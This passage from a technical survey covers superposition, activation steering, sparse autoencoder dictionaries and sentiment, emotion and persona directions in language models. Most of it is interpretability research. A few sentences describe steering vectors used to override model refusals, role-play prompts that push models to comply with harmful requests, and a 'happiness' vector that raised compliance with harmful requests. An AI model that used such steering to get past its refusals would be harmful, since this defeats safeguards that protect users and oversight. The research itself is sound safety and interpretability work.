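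There are exceptions when the directions are not in general position. For example, a model could reserve one dimension for a very important concept and fit all the others into the remaining d − 1. That concept could then be edited selectively, even though the full set of directions is over-complete.

However, a user may not need to protect every readout. If the directions are in general position, an edit can change one readout and leave any chosen set of up to d − 1 others exactly unchanged. The formula for u is the same, except that the span includes only the protected readouts.

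The "formal", "cheerful" and "technical" directions from the previous section show the cost. They are

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

If each direction serves as its own readout, adding w₁ changes the three readings by 1, −½ and −½, so the text becomes more formal but less cheerful and less technical.

Suppose the user wants to keep the text equally cheerful. Removing the part of w₁ along w₂ leaves w₁ + ½w₂ = (0.75, 0.433). This vector raises "formal" by only 0.75, so we divide it by 0.75 to get u = (1, 0.577).

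| Edit | Formal | Cheerful | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add w₁ | +1 | −½ | −½ |
| Add u, which protects "cheerful" | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Protecting "cheerful" doubles the effect on "technical". The three directions sum to zero, so the three changes must also sum to zero, and raising formality by 1 always lowers the other two by a total of 1. Splitting that decrease evenly gives the smallest total squared side effect, ½ compared with 1 for the edit that protects "cheerful". For larger sets, Borobia and colleagues give a formula for the readout with the least total squared interference. Swapping the roles of readouts and concept directions turns it into a formula for the edit with the least total squared side effect.

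With thousands of dimensions, protection can be much cheaper. If the readouts are random, protecting p of them leaves about 1 − p/d of the squared length of the target's readout available. The edit must be longer to compensate, and a longer edit has a larger effect on everything unprotected. For a ten-unit push at d = 4,096, this works out as follows:

| Protected readouts | Length of the edit | Typical shift in an unprotected concept |
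|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 0.18 |
| 3,000 | 19.3 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 65.3 | 1.0 |

Protecting 1,000 concepts makes the edit only 15% longer, but protecting 4,000 makes it more than six times as long, and the typical side effect grows in proportion to the edit's length. So someone with a fixed list of concepts to preserve can protect them exactly with a slightly longer edit, if the list is much shorter than the model's width and the readouts aren't crowded around the target.

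*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tries this with a single protected direction. A model trained or steered not to give in to users who offer no good reason, which the paper calls sycophancy, may also stop accepting good corrections. The paper finds one direction for unsupported yielding, v_y, and another for rational updating, v_u. It then projects v_u out of v_y before steering, so that steering leaves the reading along v_u exactly unchanged. This preserves the behaviour only if the model's later layers also read rational updating along v_u, which the projection can't guarantee. The paper presents the method as a preliminary exploration and evaluates it only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

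### Why small side effects often disappear

A shifted reading changes the output only if later layers react to it. Many units in a network have a threshold. A simple one computes

max(0, r_j·h − b)

and stays at zero until the reading exceeds b. Interference below the threshold has no effect on such a unit.

Side effects can be invisible at one steering strength and widespread at two or three times that strength. Suppose every silent concept in the bank of 135,000 random directions starts at zero and has a threshold of 1. A push of 10 units switches on none of them, because the largest shift is about 0.8. A push of 20 units switches on about 90, and a push of 30 units switches on about 2,200.

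The threshold protects only inactive concepts. If a concept is already above its threshold, even a small shift changes its output. Shi and colleagues also point out that a higher threshold means subtracting a larger b, which weakens the signals of concepts that are present.

When only "formal" is active among the three directions in the plane, with strength t, the readings along the other two are −t/2. A threshold at zero removes these negative readings, so all three readings are exactly right. But equal amounts of all three concepts cancel, so no decoder can tell that activation from one with no concepts at all. Steering can cause this when a text is equally cheerful and technical, because adding the same amount of "formal" would erase all three.

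Experiments also show that trained language models tolerate small changes to their activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the activations after the first layer from one prompt's values to another's. The output hardly changed within large regions, but a small step at the boundary between regions could change it a lot. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

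*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes the same flat response to small changes and notes that it is more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. Its experiments therefore change activations at an early layer and measure the response near the end of the network. Single thresholds may not fully explain the flat response, since each layer in between could undo part of the change.

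This robustness also makes the intended change harder. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes basins, which are regions that a model's layers pull nearby activations towards. Steering moves an activation from one basin to another. In the paper's experiments, adjusting the strength to carry each activation into a new basin switched the output language better than using one fixed strength. Steering that is too weak may have no lasting effect, and the strength needed varies from one activation to another.

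Strong steering brings diminishing returns. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. Concepts nearly orthogonal to the steering vector may not change, while others can respond in different ways. Once the curve flattens, more strength adds little to the target's probability, but the interference in the readings keeps growing in proportion to the strength.

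Steering at high strengths can make the output unusable. Khan and colleagues discarded outputs that were nearly empty, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or had extremely low probability under the unsteered model. At layer 20, they discarded about 24% of their results. In image models, overly strong edits can visibly damage the picture.

### Steering directions that contain other concepts

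So far, the push has followed the concept's own direction, but a difference of means also contains anything else that differs between its two sets of examples. If the activations are sums of concept directions, it is

μ = c₀v₀ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

where v₀ is the target's direction and each c is the difference in a concept's average strength between the two sets. Ideally, only c₀ would be nonzero.

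Such contamination can shift a concept far more than the overlap between random directions does. Suppose that the positive film reviews are one unit higher on "praise" and half a unit higher on "French". A push that adds ten units of praise then also adds five units of French, even if the two directions are orthogonal. In the random bank above, overlap alone shifted the most affected concept by less than one unit.

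*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tests how well a difference of means recovers a known direction in artificial activations. It uses 6,000 runs, each with 400 pairs of examples. The activations had 512 to 5,120 dimensions, with up to 100 times as many concepts as dimensions. Each activation contained the target concept and 20 to 120 randomly chosen others. The target's average strength differed between the positive and negative sets by 0.2 to 1.8.

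A signal-to-noise ratio was the best candidate for predicting, without knowledge of the true direction, whether a steering vector would work. It divides the squared length of the difference of means by the total variance within the two sets. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of other active concepts and about zero with the largest overlap between concept directions.

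The same ratio also predicted steering in real models. In tests of six language models on 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety, the ratio's correlation with the effect of steering was between 0.69 and 0.82 for each model. The researchers measured that effect by how steadily a stronger push raised the model's preference for the desired answer to multiple-choice questions. They did not test whether the steered model still wrote fluent text.

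These results suggest that a clean estimate of the direction matters more than how crowded the space is. The evidence on crowding is limited, however, because overlap in the artificial data could not exceed 0.24, whereas the Gemma entries that Khan and colleagues measured had average nearest-neighbour similarities of about 0.4 to 0.55.

The artificial data also left out the problem with the French reviews, because the other concepts appeared at random in both sets. They contaminated the estimate only by chance, and that error shrinks as the number of examples grows. If praise and French go together throughout the data, more examples of the same kind won't separate them. The user has to balance the two sets by language or find a direction for French and project it out.

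## Does a large dictionary show that the model has that many concepts?

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have far more or far fewer entries than the model has concepts. Researchers choose the number of entries before training, and training can spread one concept over many entries or miss a concept. Some dictionaries have over a hundred times as many entries as the model has dimensions. People often cite them to support the counting argument's premise that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, but their size alone doesn't show this.

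### What larger dictionaries find

The Golden Gate Bridge entry came from a 2024 project in which researchers at Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 33.5 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened selected entries, the model's output changed as the entries' labels suggested. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues note in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that a larger dictionary from that project had entries for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

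Later dictionaries are open for anyone to study. Leask and colleagues compared eight of them for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with a width of 768. These are five of the eight:

| Entries | Multiple of the width | Average number active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 4 | 42 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 16 | 44 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 64 | 42 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 128 | 44 | 1.14 |

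With 768 independent directions and no limits on the strengths, one could rebuild every activation exactly. The larger dictionaries make the rebuilt activations more accurate when only about 40 entries are active.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the extra entries carry new information by moving entries one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An entry that lowered the error had added information, while one that raised it duplicated something the smaller dictionary already represented. When they moved entries from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768, the outcome depended mostly on whether the smaller dictionary already had a similar direction. The larger dictionary had 657 entries with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller one, and such entries tended to reduce the error. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts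 had a similarity of only about 0.3.

So larger dictionaries contain things that smaller ones lack. But the other 879 entries, more than half of the larger dictionary, mostly repeated what was already in the smaller one.

The error in the table also keeps falling, whereas it might level off once every concept had an entry. This could mean that GPT-2 Small has more than 98,304 concepts, but a dictionary that keeps splitting the same concepts into more entries would produce a similar decline.

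### Splitting and combining concepts

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) illustrates splitting with points from two round (Gaussian) clusters in 100 dimensions. The ideal dictionary would have two entries, one per cluster, but a dictionary with many more scores better on the training objective.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose both cluster centres are far from the origin, and each coordinate of a point differs from the centre's by random noise with variance 1. An entry that points at the centre can match the point only along that line. The noise in the other 99 directions remains, so the average squared error is 99.

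We can now replace each entry with 500 variants, each tilted away from the centre in a different random direction. For any point, the best of the 500 tilts captures about 3 units of the noise and reduces the squared error by about 9, to 90. Every point still needs only one active entry, so a penalty on the number of active entries stays the same. The 1,000-entry dictionary therefore has a lower loss than the best two-entry dictionary, although the data contain only two concepts.

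Sparsity also favours entries that combine concepts. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one entry for each colour and each shape has six entries and uses two to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with one entry for each combination has nine and uses only one. For 100 colours and 100 shapes, the same change would increase the dictionary from 200 entries to 10,000 without adding a concept.

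Concepts that contain other concepts cause a further problem. According to *A is for Absorption*, an entry for "math" in a small dictionary may split into "algebra", "geometry" and so on in a larger one. The general entry may then fail to activate on inputs where it should, because a more specific entry has absorbed its role. This affects steering as well as counting, because clamping "math" to zero would leave behind any mathematical content that the "geometry" entry now carries.

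Leask and colleagues tried to undo the combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The second dictionary had 2,304 entries and rebuilt each original direction from about four of them. The original direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

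To test whether these breakdowns made sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked which of five original entries the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The second dictionary accounted for 55% of the variance in the original directions. Four directions picked from 2,304 random ones would capture only about 5% of a random vector, so much of the large dictionary consists of combinations. But the other 45% is unexplained, and the second dictionary's 2,304 directions are three times the width of GPT-2 Small. The result shows a lot of redundancy, but it doesn't show that the concepts would fit into 768 dimensions.

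### Days, years and other concepts with several dimensions

Concepts that need more than one direction, such as the circle of days of the week, make counting harder still. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for both days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, another open language model, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

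Two directions can also represent two separate concepts, so Engels and colleagues call a concept irreducible only if no rotation or shift separates it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test if they vary independently, but a position on a circle passes because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

A plane has two dimensions, but a sparse autoencoder may use many entries to cover a circle in it. Consider a circle of radius 1. Three entries at 120 degrees to each other can rebuild every point exactly, but most points need two of them at once. If only one entry may be active, the error depends on how many entries there are:

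| Entries around the circle | Active at once | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.001 |

This is why Engels and colleagues expect many dictionary entries for one such concept. The number of entries needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the concept varies.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats training as dividing a fixed number of dictionary entries among concepts, with common concepts counting for more. An extra entry then goes wherever it reduces the expected error most, so a common concept such as the date could be assigned dozens of entries before a rare one has any.

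Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five designs of sparse autoencoder, with dictionaries 8 and 16 times the model's width, and examined concepts such as days, years, colours and temperature. Different entries responded to different parts of the space that a concept occupies, with a lot of overlap, whereas ideally a small fixed group of entries would span the whole space. For the concept of years, most of the dictionaries had some entries that followed the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that followed the decade. On average, adding entries kept improving the reconstruction well after they outnumbered the dimensions the concept occupied.

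Merging entries with similar directions may not correct the count. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping entries this way, but when Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping the entries for colours, days and temperature, similarity of direction did not separate the three concepts. Grouping by patterns of joint activity worked better, because entries for different parts of one concept are active together or exclude each other in regular ways.

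Engels and colleagues keep the idea of superposition but restate it as storing far more low-dimensional concepts than the model has dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues also keep it, and say it occurs when the number of dimensions each concept occupies, summed over all concepts, exceeds the model's number of dimensions, d. The days of the week then add two dimensions to the total, however many dictionary entries represent them.

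Researchers disagree about whether the circle of days is one continuous concept. Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's outputs changed smoothly as they moved activations from one day's average to the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The change was smoother at a layer close to the output.

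Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 excerpts of ordinary text ending in the name of a day. The activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them. Naming a time of day moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Most of the information about the hour lay outside the plane of the circle, and pushing activations along that out-of-plane component shifted the model's predicted hour by one or two hours.

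If the days of the week are seven separate states, a dictionary with seven entries for them isn't splitting a single concept. But the states lie close to a plane, so combinations of two directions are enough to move an activation from any day to any other.

### How well random directions score

It seems reasonable to count a dictionary entry as one of the model's concepts if people can describe what the entry responds to and editing it has the expected effect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this reasoning by preventing sparse autoencoders from learning properly.

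Their main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. In one control, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained everything else. In a second, "soft-frozen" control, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder's directions instead.

The table compares the soft-frozen control with full training on four common tests.

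| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting an entry's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a named concept with one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might try to move Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

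These results are less damaging than they appear, because a direction can learn a lot and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start. For example, it can combine 0.8 of that start with 0.6 of any direction at right angles to it. With fully random decoder directions, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. So learning the directions helps, especially for reconstruction and editing.

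In one comparison of concept detection, however, the dictionary with fully random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match a given concept by chance. An entry with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has a matching direction.

### Concepts that dictionaries miss

Dictionaries can also undercount. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 at a time. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 entries and the right level of sparsity.

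When all the concepts were equally common, three of the designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of them found 3 out of 3,200. A direction counted as found if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, found 99.9%. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, the fourth design found only 43%, and the others found 7 to 9%. Nearly all the directions they found belonged to the most common concepts.

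These artificial concepts occurred independently of each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, with correlated concepts and hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog". It has 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. None of the designs they tested performed perfectly, even though every concept was linear by construction.

Their results also give reason for caution about matching pursuit, the step-by-step method that had the lowest text-prediction error in Vompa's comparison. On the artificial data, it improved reconstruction by using the overlap between directions, without learning the true directions.

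Some failures follow from the training objective. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that a dictionary's entries will mix concepts if it may use fewer active entries than there are active concepts. Suppose that two orthogonal concepts sometimes occur together, each with strength 1, and that only one entry can be active. If the first entry points exactly at the first concept, it misses the second completely whenever both are present. Tilting it towards the second concept by a small angle θ reduces the squared error on those inputs by about 2θ and raises it by only about θ² on inputs with the first concept alone, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. If the two concepts occur together one-tenth as often as the first occurs alone, the best tilt is about 6 degrees. If the two cases are equally common, it is about 32 degrees.

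Even with the right directions, a simple encoder can lose concepts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three directions at 120 degrees to each other, like "formal", "cheerful" and "technical" in the earlier sections. If the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the inner product with each direction is that concept's strength minus half the sum of the other two, which gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3. After the encoder sets negative values to zero, only "formal" remains, at less than half its true strength. Cui and colleagues prove that this kind of sparse autoencoder fully recovers the concepts when they are so rare that two are almost never active together, but not in general.

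In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problem is the encoder or the dictionary. They used artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts and fewer dimensions than concepts. They replaced the encoder with a search for a sparse list of concept strengths for each activation, and scored the results by their correlation with the true strengths.

When the search had the true dictionary, the correlation was at least 0.95 at every size they tested. It was still at least 0.83 on combinations of concepts absent from the training data, so the activations did contain the information. But when the search used a dictionary from a sparse autoencoder, it did no better than the original encoder, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong.

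An older method, which alternates between searching for strengths and updating the dictionary, learned good directions on small problems but not on large ones. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, its correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 examples. With 10,000 concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.3. At 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones.

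Nobody knows the true dictionary for real activations from Gemma-2-2B, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well each method's output could classify text. The older method averaged 95.8% across eight datasets, a sparse autoencoder 94.6% and a classifier on the raw activations 95.6%. The small differences show that the older method is usable on a real model, but they don't measure how many of the model's concepts it found.

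### What remains of the premise

Counting concepts also requires a rule for when two entries are the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares entries by their directions, by when they are active and by their effects on the output, and shows that these comparisons can give different results. Two entries can have the same direction but never be active together. Entries with orthogonal directions can be active together every time, and can even have the same effect on the output.

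Whether to count two dictionary entries with the same direction as one or two depends on the edit. They are interchangeable when steering by adding vectors, but not when clamping entries, because they activate on different inputs.

None of these results refutes superposition. A dictionary of 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B has 32 entries for every dimension of the model. If the dictionary missed no concepts, they could fit into the model's dimensions without overlap only if splitting, combining and noise had inflated the count at least 32-fold. The two-cluster example shows that training can reward more than 32-fold splitting, but real activations may be quite different. The second dictionary of Leask and colleagues reduced 49,152 directions to 2,304, a factor of 21. However, it lost almost half the variance, and the researchers had chosen its size in advance.

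Superposition also has support that doesn't depend on dictionary sizes. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored more concepts than dimensions when the concepts were rare, and the results on reading overlapping directions show that larger models have room to do the same. So the first premise of the counting argument is plausible, but M is unknown. Even a dictionary with 33.5 million entries doesn't give a lower limit for M, because many entries may be duplicates, or an upper limit, because it may have missed some concepts.

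## Sentiment, tone and personality: behaviours moved by one direction or a few

In language models, one direction can control a broad behaviour such as sentiment, and hundreds of personality or emotion directions vary mostly along a few axes. This is compatible with superposition, because a single direction can be the sum of the directions for many finer concepts. Steering along that direction changes all of those concepts together, so finer control, such as changing a review's tone but not its verdict, requires more directions.

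### From one neuron to one direction

An early example came from a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in sequence and keeps a running summary. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford and colleagues trained one to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. According to *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019), the network matched the best specialised systems at rating reviews as positive or negative, and a single unit accounted for its decision. When the researchers fixed that unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment.

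*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) applied the method to a network with 4,096 units, steering it along one coordinate axis by setting the sentiment unit to +1 or −1.

Transformers also have a sentiment direction, but it isn't aligned with a coordinate axis. Tigges and colleagues looked for it in GPT-2 Small with five methods, including the difference of means. The five directions they found had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other and at most 0.03 with a random direction.

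To test whether a model uses the direction, they took pairs of prompts with opposite sentiment and swapped only the component along that direction, at one layer. The table shows how often this reversed the prediction of Pythia-1.4B, another open language model. The "trained" directions come from a search for the direction whose swap changes the output most. All the directions were fitted to template film reviews, and the last column shows the results on real ones.

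| Directions swapped | Template reviews reversed | Real reviews reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| One trained direction | 100% | 53.5% |
| Two trained directions | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| Three trained directions | 95.5% | 39.4% |
| One random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

One trained direction did better than two or three, probably because the extra directions fitted peculiarities of the template reviews. This doesn't prove that sentiment has only one dimension. The best two directions can never do worse than the best one, because the plane they span can include it.

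Removing the trained direction from every token at every layer of the larger Pythia-2.8B cut its accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%. Accuracy started at 100% because the researchers had kept only reviews that the model classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

Other directions also carry some of the information. When Tigges and colleagues swapped only the sentiment component at the adjectives and verbs of the template reviews, 58% of GPT-2 Small's predictions reversed, compared with 97% when they swapped everything that the relevant parts of the network read there.

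They also steered the model by adding the direction. When the model continued a film review with a glowing opening, steering it harder towards negative sentiment made the continuation more negative, and the text stayed fairly coherent.

Tigges and colleagues also found a second direction, for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If x is this direction and y is the sentiment direction, x + y represents positive words and x − y represents negative ones. A user can make a text more positive or more negative with y alone, but needs x to make it both more positive and more negative at once.

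### One vector against a larger subspace

The difference between x and y matters in a recent comparison. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tested whether a whole subspace steers better than one vector. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps some directions of an activation and shrinks others. They built one from the activations on 100 positive and 100 negative sentences. Along each principal direction of those activations, the conceptor multiplies the component by

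γ = p / (p + 1/a²)

where p is the average squared component in the sentences and a is a setting called the aperture. With a = 1, a direction with p = 9 keeps 90% of its component, and one with p = 0.25 keeps 20%.

The researchers counted how often the steered answer scored higher on the target sentiment than the unsteered one across 500 prompts. Steering with the conceptor raised the score on 68% of prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 72% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 56% in both models for the single vector.

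However, that vector was the average over all 200 sentences minus an average over random sentences. It is closer to x, the direction for charged words, than to y. An additional test in Gemma-2-2B used the usual difference between positive and negative sentences:

| Method | Wins on positive prompts | Wins on negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 76% | 48% |
| Positive minus negative | 64% | 16% |
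| Negative minus positive | 21% | 72% |

Someone who wants a more positive text can use the positive vector, and reverse it for a more negative one. With the sign chosen to match the prompt, the single vector wins 68% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the conceptor. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues treat the imbalance of the single vectors as a weakness because they wanted to strengthen whichever sentiment a prompt called for.

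The conceptor isn't a small subspace either. At an aperture of 10, its multipliers for sentiment total 189 to 198 out of a possible 200, depending on the model, so it keeps nearly all the variation among the sentences, including differences in topic and grammar. The result doesn't show that sentiment needs 200 directions, and even 200 is less than a tenth of Gemma-2-2B's width.

Conceptors may still help keep the output coherent. Across the settings tested, the single vector produced runaway or repetitive text in 30% of cases. The conceptor did so in 13% when the researchers blended its result with the original activation, but in 38% when they replaced the activation entirely.

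A single vector is more clearly limited when the desired activations form separate clusters. Suppose the unsteered activations lie around (0, 0) and the desired ones around (4, 3) and (4, −3). The difference of means is (4, 0), which points between the two clusters, so steering along it reaches neither cluster at any strength. Reaching both takes two directions and a rule for choosing between them.

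Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, give more weight to examples near the current activation, so the direction of the push depends on that activation. In tests of overriding refusals, their method beat a fixed vector in a Gemma model and a Qwen model and matched it in a Llama model.

### Hundreds of traits, a few main axes

The same approach works for personality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Given a written description of a trait, the model writes answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and the vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. People can use the vector to steer the model, or to monitor it by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector.

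Later studies extracted hundreds of such directions and used principal component analysis to measure how much they have in common. This method finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, then the axis of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester. They collected 1,200 answers per role and averaged the activations, treating full and partial role-play separately, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives the number of axes for each model.

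In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. Each emotion's vector was its average activation minus the average over all the emotions. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), Geng, Abend and colleagues contrasted opposite traits, such as joyful and miserable, on 385 scales in Qwen 2.5-7B. Two axes captured a large share of the variance among these trait directions.

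| Study | Model | Directions compared | Variance explained by the leading axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | 377–463 roles | 70% by 4 axes |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B | 377–463 roles | 70% by 8 axes |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 377–463 roles | 70% by 19 axes |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 emotions | 26% by the first, 15% by the second |

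If 377 vectors of equal length were all orthogonal, reaching 70% would take 264 axes. The roles therefore overlap a great deal.

The leading axes are also interpretable. For the roles, the first axis runs from fantastical characters to ones resembling a helpful assistant. For the emotions, the first axis separates pleasant from unpleasant and the second roughly tracks intensity. For the traits, the two main axes are social warmth and intellectual competence, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of each other.

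These percentages depend on the list of words as well as the model. Adding ten synonyms for "happy" would increase the pleasant–unpleasant axis's share without changing the model. Short lists are also weak evidence. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), three axes explain over 90% of the variance among five trait directions, but three axes would explain 75% even if the five directions were orthogonal and equally long.

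Some sets of directions are harder to reduce to a few axes. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examines directions for 15 software tools that a model can choose to call. Explaining 90% of their variance took 10 or 11 axes, compared with 13 for orthogonal vectors of equal length. Selecting one tool requires directions that separate it from the others, so a few shared axes help less here than they do for mood.

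Steering confirms that the broad axes affect behaviour. Lu and colleagues defined an Assistant Axis v as the model's average activation when answering normally minus its average over the roles. They then set a minimum τ for the reading along v. With v scaled to length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v

The edit raises the reading to τ if it is below τ and otherwise changes nothing. The researchers tested this on prompts that tell the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. The edit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

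To work well, the edit had to be applied to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. Lu and colleagues computed a separate axis for each layer, so the edit required 8 stored vectors for Qwen and 16 for Llama.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested 35 of their emotion vectors on Claude's choices between pairs of activities. They summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed text about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

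### How one direction can contain many concepts

Suppose that a model stores 50 fine-grained concepts that are all more common in positive reviews, such as praise for the acting, enjoyment of the music and recommending the film to friends. If each is one unit stronger on average in the positive examples, the difference of means is

μ = v₁ + v₂ + … + v₅₀

If the 50 directions are orthogonal and have length 1, μ has length √50, or about 7.1. Adding μ to an activation raises all 50 concepts by one unit, so one vector controls the overall sentiment. But its cosine similarity with each of the 50 directions is only 1/√50, or about 0.14, so a perfect dictionary of the model's concepts would have no entry that closely resembles μ.

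This calculation depends on how many of the 50 have to move independently, and it wouldn't change if the model stored a million other concepts. For example, someone who wants praise for the acting but not for the music can't get it by changing the strength of μ.

Real sentiment directions look like averages over varied examples. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,536 texts about 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad version in each of four tones and for each of four audiences. For every matched pair, they subtracted the bad version's activation from the good version's.

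In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference on unseen events had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with the sentiment direction from the training events. But this direction typically accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of an individual difference.

Both results can be true because averaging cancels whatever varies between examples. If each difference has one unit along the shared direction and two units in a random direction of its own, the shared part is a fifth of the squared length. Averaging 100 of these differences shrinks the random part to about 2/√100 = 0.2 units, so the average has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the shared direction.

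Some of the variation may be specific to each event and useless for steering, but not all of it is. After Du and colleagues removed the shared direction, they could still identify the tone and the audience from the remainder better than chance.

The mixture of concepts in a steering vector also helps to explain its off-target effects. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* cites earlier work in which a "happiness" vector made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

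### Reading a steering vector with a dictionary

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows that passing a steering vector through a sparse autoencoder's encoder gives misleading results, so the encoder is not a reliable way to list the concepts that may add up to the vector.

They worked with Gemma-2-2B and a difference of means for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction. The vector came from 340 pairs of prompts. They compared its strongest dictionary entries with those for a vector of all zeros, which contains no concepts:

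| Entry | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

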